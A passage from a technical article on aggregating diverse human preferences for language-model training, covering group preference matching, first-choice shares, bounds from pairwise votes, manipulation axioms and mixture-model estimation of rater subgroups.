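Now divide them into two groups of six. One group has two raters for each ranking with a on top and one for each ranking with a at the bottom. In this group a beats both b and c by 2 to 1, and b ties with c, so the distribution is 50% for a and 25% each for b and c. In the other group a loses to both by 2 to 1, which gives 20% for a and 40% each for b and c. Both groups are embeddable without taking a limit, because no pair is unanimous. In the average of the two distributions, a gets 35%, slightly more than a third.

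| Partition of the twelve raters | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of twelve | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Two groups of six, as described | 35.0% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Twelve single raters | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

In a large population with the same four rankings in equal shares, the developer could choose almost any figure between a third and a half. Divide the raters into two halves, keep the b–c comparison tied in each, and let s be the share of one half that ranks a first. The combined probability of a is then

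$$\frac12\left(\frac{s}{2-s}+\frac{1-s}{1+s}\right),$$

which rises from 1/3 when s is 1/2 to 1/2 when s is 1. Sorting the raters more cleanly by their opinion of a makes a more likely, although nobody has changed their ranking.

### What would make the answer unique

Uniqueness returns if we require each subgroup's preference matching distribution to equal its first-choice shares, the fractions of its members who rank each response first. Let $F_{ik}$ be the number of raters in subgroup k who rank response i first. The subgroup's distribution then gives i a probability of $F_{ik}/m_k$, and the average becomes

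$$p^*_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{m_k}{m}\cdot\frac{F_{ik}}{m_k}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{K}F_{ik}.$$

The subgroup sizes cancel, leaving the number of raters in the whole population who rank i first, divided by m. This value is the same for every partition. Existence also still holds, because a single rater gives 100% to their first choice under either definition.

The requirement holds for a subgroup whose full rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, because the model's first-choice shares and the preference matching distribution are both proportional to $\exp(r)$. In a finite subgroup, randomly drawn rankings will follow the model only approximately.

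With three responses, an embeddable subgroup can meet the requirement only with Plackett–Luce rankings. Anyone who prefers a to b without ranking a first must rank c, a, b, so the share of raters with that ranking is the share who prefer a to b minus the share who rank a first. The same subtraction works for each of the six rankings, so the pairwise table and the first-choice shares together determine the profile. A Plackett–Luce model with the same scores has the same table and first-choice shares, so it must produce the same profile. For single rankings, this holds in the limit.

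This condition is demanding. Two opposed raters fail it, because equal Plackett–Luce scores would make all six rankings equally common, so b would come first a third of the time. The pairwise table is the same in both cases, so a developer who has only that table can't check the condition, even with perfectly accurate data.

A developer might instead use as few subgroups as possible, but this doesn't always give a single result. Suppose three raters rank a, b, c; c, b, a; and c, a, b. The three together are not embeddable, so the minimum is two subgroups. If the rater with c, a, b is alone, the other two tie on every pair, so their distribution is uniform and the combined result is 2/9 for a, 2/9 for b and 5/9 for c. If the rater with a, b, c is alone, the other two both rank c first and split evenly over a and b, so their distribution puts everything on c and the combined result is 1/3 for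 a, 0 for b and 2/3 for c.

Another option is to keep everyone together if the whole profile is embeddable and separate all the raters if it isn't. This gives one answer for each profile, but a tiny change in the data can alter it drastically. Suppose 500 raters rank a, b, c and 500 rank c, b, a. The profile is embeddable, and each response gets one third. If one rater switches from c, b, a to a, b, c, the shares preferring a to b, b to c, and a to c are all 50.1%. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two shares imply that the third is 50.2%, so the profile is no longer embeddable. The developer would then separate the raters, and the distribution would jump to 50.1% for a, 0% for the compromise response b, and 49.9% for c.

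First-choice shares avoid such jumps, but they conflict with the paper's first axiom, preference matching. The profile of the two opposed raters is embeddable as a whole, so the axiom requires one third for each response, but the first-choice shares are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. Xiao and colleagues hope that future methods can satisfy all three of their axioms. First-choice shares can't do so on every complete profile, but they do satisfy preference equivalence, because if renaming the responses leaves the profile unchanged and turns i into j, then i and j must have the same number of first places.

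### Counting first places

Xiao and colleagues themselves point out that a developer needn't identify any subgroups. They suggest estimating the probability of each response as

$$p^*_i\approx\frac{\text{number of raters who rank } i \text{ first}}{m},$$

and then putting these estimates into a reweighted training loss. They derive the shortcut from the existence proof: when every rater is alone and $\epsilon$ goes to zero, each rater's distribution moves entirely onto their favourite, and the average becomes a count of first places.

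The paper calls the first-choice share an approximation, but its accuracy depends on how the raters are partitioned. If each rater is a separate group, it is exact in the limit. If the twelve raters above form a single group, it gives response a 50%, while the matching distribution gives it 33.3%. This difference would remain however many raters with the same mix of rankings were added. So I think it makes sense to drop "approximately" and treat the first-choice share as the definition, which preserves both theorems and the paper's answer for Condorcet's equal thirds.

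Read in this way, group preference matching is random dictatorship, a rule long studied in social choice theory. This rule picks one rater at random and returns that rater's first choice, so each response's probability is the share of raters who rank it first. Existing results about random dictatorship carry over directly, because rules in social choice and in preference matching both take a profile of preferences and return a probability for each option. The two settings differ in how they interpret these probabilities. Xiao and colleagues distinguish their work from social choice research on such rules because that research usually concerns each candidate's chance of winning.

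The simplification ignores how raters order the responses below first place. In the 45–35–20 profile, suppose the largest group ranked a, c, b instead of a, b, c. Then 65% of raters would prefer c to b and 55% would prefer c to a, making c the Condorcet winner. Its probability would stay at 20%, because only 20% of raters would rank it first. A matching distribution reflects every pairwise preference, so the original definition can use this information, but only when raters with different rankings share a subgroup. These mixed subgroups also make the result depend on the partition.

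Estimating first-choice shares requires data that many developers don't collect. A rater who compares two responses out of ten doesn't reveal their favourite among the ten. The developer also needs many raters for each prompt. With a single rater, the estimate always gives 100% to one response. With five raters drawn at random, a response whose true first-choice share is 20% receives no first places about 33% of the time. Even with 100 raters, an estimate of a 45% share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation of their modified training objective is that it needs many more raters and much more data.

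### How the rule differs from a mixture model

The formula for group preference matching resembles that of a mixture model, in which each rater belongs to one of several unseen types. In a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, the probability of observing a ranking $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,P_{\mathrm{PL}}(\tau\mid r^{(k)}),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of raters who belong to type k and $r^{(k)}$ is that type's set of scores. Analysts usually estimate the shares and scores together by maximum likelihood, often with an algorithm that alternates between estimating each rater's probable type and refitting the scores.

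Xiao and colleagues regard the resemblance as superficial. They describe their rule as a fixed calculation from the recorded preferences. Its subgroups are explicit sets of raters, and it requires no assumption about how the rankings arose. A mixture model, by contrast, is a hypothesis about the process that produced the rankings, and an analyst has to infer who belongs to which type. A mixture model also averages probabilities of whole rankings, whereas group preference matching averages probabilities of responses.

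In a mixture model, raters of the same type can rank responses differently by chance, so two opposed raters could belong to one type that scores all responses equally or to two types with opposite tastes. With one type, each of the six rankings has a probability of 1/6, and the chance of the two observed rankings is 1/36. With two equally common types that never deviate from their own ranking, that chance is 1/4. The likelihood is therefore higher with two types, but a model with more types has more freedom to fit the data, and two rankings are far too little evidence to settle the question. Group preference matching leaves the choice between one subgroup and two to the developer, whereas a mixture model bases it on evidence.

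However, Xiao and colleagues overstate the difference between the approaches. With three responses, the subgroup partition stops mattering if every subgroup follows Plackett–Luce. A population of such subgroups has the same ranking frequencies as a Plackett–Luce mixture with each $\pi_k$ equal to $m_k/m$. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters had weights of 3, 2 and 1 and 40% had weights of 1, 1 and 4, both approaches give 36.7% for a, 26.7% for b and 36.7% for c. These are also the shares of the population that would rank each response first, so a developer who has everyone's complete ranking can find them by counting first choices. The types are useful when the developer has only pairwise comparisons and must infer the first choices from them.

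## What pairwise votes reveal about group sizes

Most developers have only pairwise comparisons, often with no record of which ones came from the same rater. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out what can be inferred from such data about the first-choice shares, and used this to build a response distribution. They note that Xiao and colleagues proposed group preference matching but gave no algorithm that achieves it.

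### Two populations with the same table

Suppose one population splits equally among the rankings a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b. In another, two thirds of raters rank a, b, c and one third rank c, b, a. In both populations, two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer a to c, and two thirds prefer b to c. But the first-choice shares for a, b and c are one third each in the first population and 2/3, 0 and 1/3 in the second. Kim and colleagues use this example to show that no method based on the pairwise table alone can always return the first-choice shares. Such a method would give the same answer for both populations, so it would be wrong about at least one. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the two populations' exact tables are identical.

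The table has too few numbers to determine a profile. With three responses, a profile consists of six shares, one for each possible ranking. The shares add up to 1, so five can vary freely, but the table has only three numbers, one for each pair. With ten responses, more than 3.6 million shares can vary freely, and the table has only 45 numbers. The table doesn't determine first-choice shares, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous comparisons don't determine the raters' average reward either.

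Forcing raters to choose between two responses adds another ambiguity, which *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines. An even split may come from lasting differences between raters, from judgments that neither option expresses, such as indifference, or from both.

### An upper bound on each share

The table does limit the possibilities. A rater who ranks response i first prefers it to every other response, so the share who prefer i to j can't be smaller than i's first-choice share $w_i$. This holds for every opponent j, including the one against which i does worst:

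$$w_i\le u_i,\qquad u_i=\min_{j\neq i}P(i\succ j).$$

The shares must also add up to 1, which gives a lower bound. Even if every other response reaches its upper bound, response $i$ still has the remaining share, so $w_i\ge 1-\sum_{j\ne i}u_j$.

In the 45–35–20 profile, a gets its lowest vote against c (45%), b against a (35%), and c against b (20%). Each response's first-choice share can be at most its lowest vote, and these limits add up to 100%. Since the shares must also add up to 100%, they can only be 45%, 35% and 20%. With three responses, these shares and the table together also determine the rest of the profile.

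The majority cycle makes this possible. In any cycle of three responses where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the bounds add up to 1 plus the share of raters who hold one of the other three rankings (a, c, b; c, b, a; or b, a, c). If 5% of the population switched to a, c, b and the three original groups shrank in proportion, the bounds would add up to 1.05, and the table would still determine each first-choice share to within 5 percentage points.

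Without a cycle, the bounds can leave much more room.

| Pairwise table | Sum of bounds | Share for a | Share for b | Share for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–35–20 profile | 1 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Two thirds for a over b, a over c, b over c | 4/3 | 33–67% | 0–33% | 0–33% |
| All pairs tied | 3/2 | 0–50% | 0–50% | 0–50% |

A table of ties, like that of the two opposed raters, is the worst case here.

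For three responses, these ranges are exact. Each ranking's share is a pairwise result minus a first-choice share, so it can't be negative if the first-choice shares are within the bounds. Any first-choice shares that are within the bounds and add up to 1 therefore produce a valid profile.

With four or more responses, the full table can contain information that the bounds leave out. Suppose every rater prefers both a and b to d, and raters split evenly on every other pair. Half the raters then prefer d to c, so they must also prefer a and b to c. Since only half the raters prefer a to c, and only half prefer b to c, the other half must rank c first. The table therefore fixes c's first-choice share at 50%, whereas the bounds allow anything from 0 to 50%. Kim and colleagues accept this loss of information because the exact set of possible shares is hard to compute, while their approximation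 needs only one bound per response.

With 1,000 comparisons for each pair in the 45–35–20 profile, the estimated bounds would add up to 1 on average, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Sampling error would push the sum below 1 in roughly half of such samples, and then no set of shares could satisfy all the bounds.

### Building a distribution from the bounds

Kim and colleagues give each response a probability in proportion to its upper bound:

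$$\pi_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

Because $u_i\ge w_i$, each response gets at least a fraction $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its first-choice share. The developer can calculate this fraction from the table without knowing the shares. It is 1 for the 45–35–20 profile, where the rule returns 45%, 35% and 20%, and 3/4 for the table of two-thirds majorities, where the rule returns 50%, 25% and 25%. A fraction of 3/4 means that at least three quarters of the model's answers follow the true first-choice shares, and the rest may follow another distribution.

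If the developer knows only the bounds, no other distribution has a better guarantee. Any share might equal its upper bound, so the guarantee depends on the smallest ratio $\pi_i/u_i$. The rule makes all these ratios equal, and raising one would lower another.

The paper turns this idea into an axiom called population-proportional alignment, which requires

$$\frac{\pi_i}{w_i}\ge\alpha$$

for every response that someone ranks first. The number α must be above zero but may depend on the profile. As a yes-or-no test, the axiom is therefore weak, since it only forbids a rule from giving zero probability to somebody's first choice. The size of α matters more. Kim and colleagues prove that their rule achieves at least

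$$\alpha=\frac{1}{(N-1)(1-w_{(1)})+(1-w_{(2)})+(n-N)(1-\delta)},$$

where n is the number of responses, and $w_{(1)}$ and $w_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest first-choice shares. N counts the responses that don't lose to any single rival by a share of δ or more, and the developer may choose any δ between 0 and 1.

The denominator is an upper limit on the sum of the bounds. A response that loses to some rival by at least δ has a bound of at most $1-\delta$. Every response other than the most popular has a bound of at most $1-w_{(1)}$, because the raters who rank the most popular response first vote for it over every other response. The guarantee is therefore strong when raters reject most responses by large margins, or when one response is almost everyone's favourite. In simulations with 20 responses and 1,000 raters, whose rankings came from a common set of scores plus noise, $1/\sum_j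 u_j$ averaged 0.336 and the formula gave 0.125. A uniform distribution would guarantee only 0.05.

No method that uses only the table can guarantee a ratio above 2/n on every profile. If all pairs tie, some response must get a probability of at most 1/n. That response could be the first choice of half the raters and the last choice of the other half, which would make its ratio at most 2/n.

This limit matters in practice because language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Suppose half of the raters want a short answer and half want a long one. The model offers one short answer and nine paraphrases of the long one, and raters have no consistent preference among the paraphrases. All pairs tie, so the rule gives each of the ten answers 10%, even though half the raters prefer the short one. Merging the paraphrases before applying the rule would give the short and long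 answers 50% each.

The rule also fails Xiao and colleagues' preference matching axiom when there are more than two responses. If three responses have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the preference matching distribution is 50%, 33.3% and 16.7%. The bounds are 3/5, 2/5 and 1/4, so the rule returns 48%, 32% and 20%, which gives the weakest response slightly more than the axiom requires.

### How much a group can gain by misreporting

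The paper's second new axiom limits the influence of dishonest ratings. Let group k consist of everyone who ranks response k first, and suppose its members coordinate and report any rankings they like. Population-bounded manipulability requires the resulting probability of k to satisfy

$$\pi'_k\le\gamma_1 w_k+\gamma_2,\qquad \gamma_1>0,\quad \gamma_1+\gamma_2=1.$$

Only a group that makes up the whole population can then make its favourite certain. A larger $\gamma_1$ gives more protection, and $\gamma_1=1$ would limit every group to its true share.

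Under the rule based on bounds, a group gains nothing by moving its favourite out of first place. It can still lower its rivals' bounds by changing the order of the responses further down. But each rival's bound stays at or above the share of raters who honestly rank that rival first, and these shares add up to $1-w_k$. Therefore

$$\pi'_k\le\frac{u_k}{u_k+1-w_k}\le\frac{1+w_k}{2},$$

which satisfies the axiom with $\gamma_1=\gamma_2=1/2$.

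In the population that splits equally among the rankings a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b, honest votes give b a probability of 25%. If b's supporters report b, c, a instead, they lower a's result against c, and all three bounds become one third. This raises b's probability to 33.3%, which is exactly the first limit above and well below the second, 66.7%. The lie also happens to produce the correct first-choice shares, because honest voting under-represented b's supporters.

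In the 45–35–20 profile, $u_k=w_k$ for every group, so the first limit equals the group's true share and no group can increase its favourite's probability. Neither result covers a group that lies to help its second choice, because Kim and colleagues measure a group's benefit only by the probability of its favourite.

The rule also satisfies two older axioms. Moving a response up in someone's ranking can't reduce its probability, and if everyone prefers one response to another, the less preferred response can't get a higher probability. In fact, the rule gives that response zero probability.

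### Moving towards the Condorcet winner

Some developers may want to favour a response that beats all the others. They can't guarantee this response a probability of 100% and also satisfy proportional alignment, since even a 60–40 split between two responses would leave the minority with nothing. Kim and colleagues offer a compromise with an adjustable setting $\beta\ge0$:

$$\pi_i=\frac{u_i\exp(\beta u_i)}{\sum_j u_j\exp(\beta u_j)}.$$

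At β = 0, this is the original rule. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest bound, the one whose worst pairwise result is best. Only a Condorcet winner can have a bound above one half, so if there is one, its probability approaches 1.

How large β must be depends on the closest contest. If the Condorcet winner's worst result is $u_i$, its probability is at least q whenever

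$$\beta\ge\frac{1}{u_i-1/2}\log\frac{(n-1)q}{1-q}.$$

With ten responses, a worst result of 55% and a target of 90%, a β of about 88 is enough. The paper's version of this condition is too lenient because it has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator inside the logarithm. For a 60–40 split between two responses, the paper's condition implies that the winner gets two thirds of the probability at β = 0, but the rule gives it 60%.

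The 45–35–20 profile has no Condorcet winner, but raising β still concentrates the distribution on one response. At β = 5 the distribution is 62.5% for a, 29.5% for b and 8.0% for c, and it approaches 100% for a as β grows, even though 55% of raters prefer c to a. A developer who uses a high β on divided raters therefore gives up proportionality without necessarily getting a response that a majority prefers to each alternative.

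### Tests on films and language models

Kim and colleagues first tested the rule on 1,297 rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. They drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons in each of 50 repetitions. One baseline, RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, always picks the film with the highest score. The other, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), looks for a distribution that no other distribution beats in expected pairwise votes.

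The researchers measured how often each method's choice beat a random film. They also computed the ratio of each film's probability to the share of raters who ranked it first, and recorded the smallest ratio for each method. RLHF's choice beat a random film 77.8% of the time and NLHF's did so 77.1% of the time, but both methods had a smallest ratio of 0. At β = 0, the new rule had a win rate of 59.9% and a smallest ratio of 0.487. As β rose, its win rate climbed to 77.8% and its smallest ratio fell to 0. When a single group misreported its preferences, it raised its favourite film's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 points under NLHF and 0.09 points under the new rule at β = 1.

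RLHF gets a zero because a method that always picks the same film gives nothing to the supporters of some other film. We can infer little from this about models that sample their responses. The softmax of Bradley–Terry scores would have been a better comparison because it gives every response some probability. For the 45–35–20 profile, its smallest ratio is 0.83, because a gets 37.2% instead of 45%.

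The bounds on the film shares average 18.9%, which Kim and colleagues also call meaningfully tight. But the true shares of 20 films average 5%, so the average bound is nearly four times the average true share. The bounds add up to about 3.8, which guarantees a ratio of only 0.26. The measured ratio of 0.487 is much better, but a developer would need full rankings to know that.

The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on two kinds of data. The first was a synthetic set with ten questions about favourite colours and ten possible colours. The team drew 10,000 comparisons from the rankings of 1,000 simulated raters. The second used 52,000 prompts from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, with two kinds of answer to each. In one version, 80% of raters wanted an answer for a primary school child and 20% wanted one for a PhD student. In the other, 80% wanted a friendly answer and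 20% wanted an unfriendly one. The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Data | Method | Win rate against the original model | Smallest ratio to first-choice share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | New rule, β = 0 | 61.6% | 0.088 |
| Colours | New rule, β = 1 | 84.3% | 0.0003 |
| Colours | DPO | 85.7% | 0.000 |
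| Expertise | New rule, β = 0 | 76.1% | 0.143 |
| Expertise | New rule, β = 1 | 76.4% | 0.127 |
| Expertise | DPO | 77.0% | 0.132 |
| Style | New rule, β = 0 | 84.0% | 0.501 |
| Style | New rule, β = 1 | 85.3% | 0.364 |
| Style | DPO | 84.8% | 0.379 |

The new rule at β = 0 has the best ratio on all three tasks, but the ratios are low. Its ratio on the colours is 0.088. Picking at random would have achieved at least 0.1, because it would give each colour 10% and no colour's first-choice share can exceed 100%.

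The Alpaca-GPT4 tasks have only two kinds of answer, so the pairwise votes give the 80–20 split directly and the tasks don't test recovery from an ambiguous table. The correct distribution has a ratio of 1. If the minority's answers were the underrepresented ones, they made up about 3% of the output for expertise and 10% for style, instead of 20%. Kim and colleagues attribute the blurred effect of β to noise in the GPT-4.1 model that classified the answers, but training error may also have contributed.

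The style win rates are puzzling too. If 80% of raters prefer friendly answers, even a model that always gives friendly answers should win at most 80% of comparisons, so the evaluation must have differed from the stated definition. The experiments support the direction of the trade-off between win rate and proportionality, but they don't yet show that a language model trained this way will give each kind of answer in proportion to the raters who prefer it.

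### Asking for the best of three

Asking raters to choose among three responses instead of two can provide much of the missing information. If there are only three responses in total, asking each rater for the best one gives the first-choice shares without any statistical model. With longer lists, raters could still judge three responses at a time, but the developer would need assumptions to combine answers about different sets of three.

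Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each rater scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style. The weights θ differ between raters. If $\psi_i$ is the list of response i's features, a rater picks i from a set S with probability

$$P(i\mid S,\theta)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot\psi_i)}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp(\theta\cdot\psi_j)}.$$

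When each rater makes only one choice between two responses, the developer can't learn how θ is distributed across the population, even with infinitely many raters. For example, if half of the population has weights θ and half has −θ, every pair ties, whatever θ is.

Asking raters to choose the best of three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one when pairwise votes can't. Suppose half of the raters give a, b and c scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Every pair ties, just as it would if all raters were indifferent. But when raters choose the best of three, a and c get 44% each and b gets 12%, while indifferent raters would give each a third. A response that everyone places in the middle is rarely chosen as the best of three.

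The general result comes from a 2012 economics paper by Fox and colleagues. If each rater picks a favourite from at least three options, the distribution of weights is the only one consistent with the choices, provided that:

- the features vary in every direction around zero
- the responses a rater sees don't depend on that rater's weights
- very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it

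One choice per rater is enough, given infinitely many raters.

This relies heavily on the assumed formula. Without it, even complete rankings of every set of three may not determine the first-choice shares when there are four responses. Suppose that in one population, a quarter of raters rank response a first and three quarters rank it third, while in another, three quarters rank it second and a quarter rank it last. In both, the order of b, c and d is random and independent of a's position. The rankings of any three responses then occur with the same frequencies in both populations, but a's first-choice share is 25% in the first and zero in the second.

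Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users who chose phrases that suited their personality. Two of the three personality types had exactly opposite tastes, and each made up 30% of the users. Each user made one choice. They used a version of DPO that fits a mixture model, with a separate language model for each type. The table gives each method's accuracy at predicting choices, using its best model for each type.

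| Method | First opposed type | Second opposed type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate models with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Having raters choose from three responses helped with the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the results with known types remained. Results for the third type were slightly worse. Part of the gain may come from having more data, because picking one response out of three rejects two alternatives.

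### Timing the choices

Another approach asks raters the same question but also records how long each takes to answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology. In this model, a rater gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches h, and the rater picks the first response, or −h, and the rater picks the second. The evidence drifts at an average rate v, which is the value the rater places on the first response minus the value placed on the second. Strong preferences therefore tend to produce fast choices. Regardless of how long the choice takes, the overall probability that the rater picks the first response is $1/(1+\exp(-2hv))$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores rescaled.

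The target is μ, the average of v over all raters. If the threshold is known, the paper derives a weight $g_h(t)$ for a choice that takes time t, such that

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i\,g_h(t_i)$$

equals μ on average, where $z_i$ is 1 if rater i picks the first response and −1 otherwise. Very fast choices count for more than very slow ones. The threshold itself can be estimated from the fastest choices, because a higher threshold makes very fast answers rarer. With this estimate, $\hat\mu$ still converges to the true average as the number of raters grows, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice.

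In the earlier painkiller example, pairwise votes favour the short answer, although the pregnancy warning does more good on average. If the few people who benefit greatly from the warning choose faster, a developer could use response times to detect its higher average benefit. But the estimated average would not show the group sizes. If half of the raters have a drift of 2 and half have −2, the estimate is zero, the same as for indifferent raters. Indifferent raters take longer to choose, so the raw times differ between these populations, but the estimator reduces the times to one average.

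In simulations, the error of a choice-only Bradley–Terry estimate stopped falling as the sample grew, while the new method's error kept falling. Echenique and colleagues also used 13,793 real decisions by 98 people who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged the estimates, and tried to recover the direction of that average from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, the new method reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley–Terry. Those are errors of roughly 4 and 6 degrees, so Bradley–Terry was already close.

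The main assumption is that all raters share one threshold. A cautious rater with strong preferences may take as long as a hasty one with weak preferences, and the method would misestimate the strength of both raters' preferences. The method is also harder to apply to language models because raters may spend much more time reading two long answers than deciding between them. The paper discusses adjustments for different thresholds and for time spent on things other than deciding, but it doesn't test the method on comparisons of text. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, though recording them would take little effort.

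### Linking votes from the same rater

A developer can also learn more from ordinary comparisons by recording who made them. Suppose each rater in the two populations with identical tables compares b with a and then b with c. A third of the raters in the first population prefer b both times, while nobody in the second does. With three responses, a rater who prefers b both times ranks it first, so the share of such raters is b's first-choice share. With n responses, finding one response's first-choice share this way takes n − 1 comparisons per rater.

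Chidambaram and colleagues show that, under the linear model, enough varied comparisons from one person can identify that person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features. Few raters will answer that many questions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that using even minimal information about the raters can work better than treating them all as alike, but that reliably learning the best policy for the average reward requires feedback from every type of user.

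## Finding the subgroups in rating data

A rater who answers only a few questions reveals little about their own preferences, but the answers of many such raters can show that a population is divided. If people who prefer a to b also tend to prefer c to d, while people who prefer b to a tend to prefer d to c, there are probably two groups with different tastes. A mixture model uses such patterns to jointly estimate the groups' sizes and preferences.

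### The likelihood of a mixture

As before, type k makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the raters and has its own scores $r^{(k)}$, and there are K types. The record $D_u$ of rater u lists the winner w and the loser l of each comparison that u made. The likelihood of all the records is

$$L=\prod_u\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{(w,l)\in D_u}\sigma\!\left(r^{(k)}_w-r^{(k)}_l\right).$$

The inner product covers all of one rater's comparisons because they come from the same type. If the developer doesn't know who made which comparison, each comparison needs its own sum over types, and the likelihood depends only on the pooled votes. For raters who give complete rankings, the Plackett–Luce probability of the ranking replaces the inner product.

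### Estimating types and scores together

If the developer knew each rater's type, fitting the scores would be easy, and if the scores were known, so would guessing the types. Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between the two problems:

1. Guess each type's scores and size.
2. Use them to compute the probability that each rater belongs to each type.
3. Refit each type's scores, counting every comparison in proportion to the rater's membership of that type, and set the type's size to the average membership.
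4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 2 is an application of Bayes' rule. The membership of rater u in type k is

$$\gamma_{uk}=\frac{\pi_k\,P(D_u\mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,P(D_u\mid j)},$$

where $P(D_u\mid k)$ is the inner product above.

Suppose raters in the 45–35–20 profile sometimes choose against their own ranking, and the current guess has three types with the right sizes. Each type gives its favourite a weight $\exp(r)$ of 9, its second choice 3 and its last choice 1. Each type then prefers a response to the next one down 75% of the time, and its favourite to its last choice 90% of the time. One rater prefers a to b and b to c.

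| Type | Size | Chance of a over b | Chance of b over c | Product of all three | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 45% | 75% | 75% | 0.253 | 86.0% |
| b, c, a | 35% | 10% | 75% | 0.026 | 8.9% |
| c, a, b | 20% | 75% | 10% | 0.015 | 5.1% |

With only the first comparison, the rater's membership in the a, b, c type would have been 64.6%. If the rater adds a third choice, c over a, the memberships return to 45%, 35% and 20%. The three choices form a cycle, which every type produces with the same probability (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10), so they contain no information about the rater's type.

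In the refit after two comparisons, each of the rater's choices counts as 0.86 of a comparison for the a, b, c type and a much smaller fraction for each of the other types. The refit is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with fractional counts. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) shows that most algorithms in a standard family for this fit are themselves special cases of EM. A full round of updates never lowers the likelihood.

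The same procedure works without a separate reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions of DPO that infer the raters' types while training a policy for each type.

### Soft membership and hard clusters

EM gives each rater a probability of belonging to each type, while hard clustering puts each rater entirely in the most likely type. Hard clustering gets the group sizes wrong when raters answer few questions, even though the definition of group preference matching seems to call for it by assigning each rater to exactly one subgroup.

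Suppose every rater in the example judges each of the three pairs once, and the developer has the correct scores and subgroup sizes. Averaging the soft memberships over the population then gives the true subgroup sizes, but counting the raters in each hard cluster does not.

| Type | True size and average soft membership | Size of the hard cluster |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 45% | 59.9% |
| b, c, a | 35% | 28.5% |
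| c, a, b | 20% | 11.6% |

This bias arises because a record that fits two types equally well always goes to the larger one, so the largest group gains some raters who belong in smaller groups. Group preference matching weights subgroups by size, so a developer whose raters have short records should use each subgroup's average soft membership as its weight.

Hard clustering can remove a small group entirely. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of raters, and its members are three times as likely as majority members to give a certain answer to each of two questions. A rater who gives both answers has only a 32% chance of belonging to the minority, because the majority is much larger. Hard clustering would therefore put nobody in the minority. A third such answer would raise the probability to 59%.

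Soft membership preserves the minority's size if the minority type's scores are correct. But EM also has to estimate those scores, and most of the comparisons it uses come from majority raters with a small membership in the minority type. The developer needs many raters, or more comparisons from each rater, to separate the two groups.

### Grouping raters by what they report about themselves

A developer could also group raters by age, country or the values they report in a survey. Each rater's group is then known from the start, even if they make only one comparison, and outsiders can understand and dispute the groups.

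The drawback is that people who share a trait may not share preferences about responses. If each country had the three rankings in the proportions 45–35–20, each would have the same majority cycle, and splitting the raters by country wouldn't help. Group preference matching requires every subgroup to be embeddable, and a demographic group may not be. A compromise is to let the type shares $\pi_k$ depend on the traits. A survey answer then shifts a rater's estimated membership before the first comparison, and the comparisons can later outweigh it.

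Raters may also not fall into types at all. Some tastes, such as how much detail a person wants, vary by degree, and any division into groups will then put similar people on opposite sides of a boundary. A hierarchical model avoids boundaries by giving each rater individual parameters, and it uses the other raters' data to keep those parameters from fitting a few answers too closely. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) presents a dataset of mental healthcare tasks annotated by clinicians and smooths the labels with a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model, which draws on each annotator's answers across questions and preserves the differences between annotators.

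### Where the updates get stuck

EM improves on its starting guess but can stop at a solution that is far from the best. If all types start with identical scores, EM gives every rater the same memberships, so each refit leaves the types identical and they never separate. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes a toy experiment with two annotators and a mixture of two copies of one model, with a tiny amount of random noise added to the copies so that they could diverge. Once the model of the annotators' behaviour was correct, training recovered both annotators' preferences, even without a record of who made each comparison.

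Random starts don't remove the problem. Suppose a developer has everyone's complete ranking in the 45–35–20 profile and fits three Plackett–Luce types. The best solution gives each ranking its own type. But the updates can settle on a solution in which two types both produce only the ranking a, b, c, and the third covers the other two rankings. Those two rankings have zero probability under the duplicated types, so no update can move the raters who hold them out of the third type.

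This faulty solution gives a combined distribution of 50% for a, 23% for b and 27% for c, instead of 45%, 35% and 20%. It puts c ahead of b because Plackett–Luce can't reproduce both the ranking b, c, a and the ranking c, a, b with one set of scores, and the compromise favours c, which both rankings place above a.

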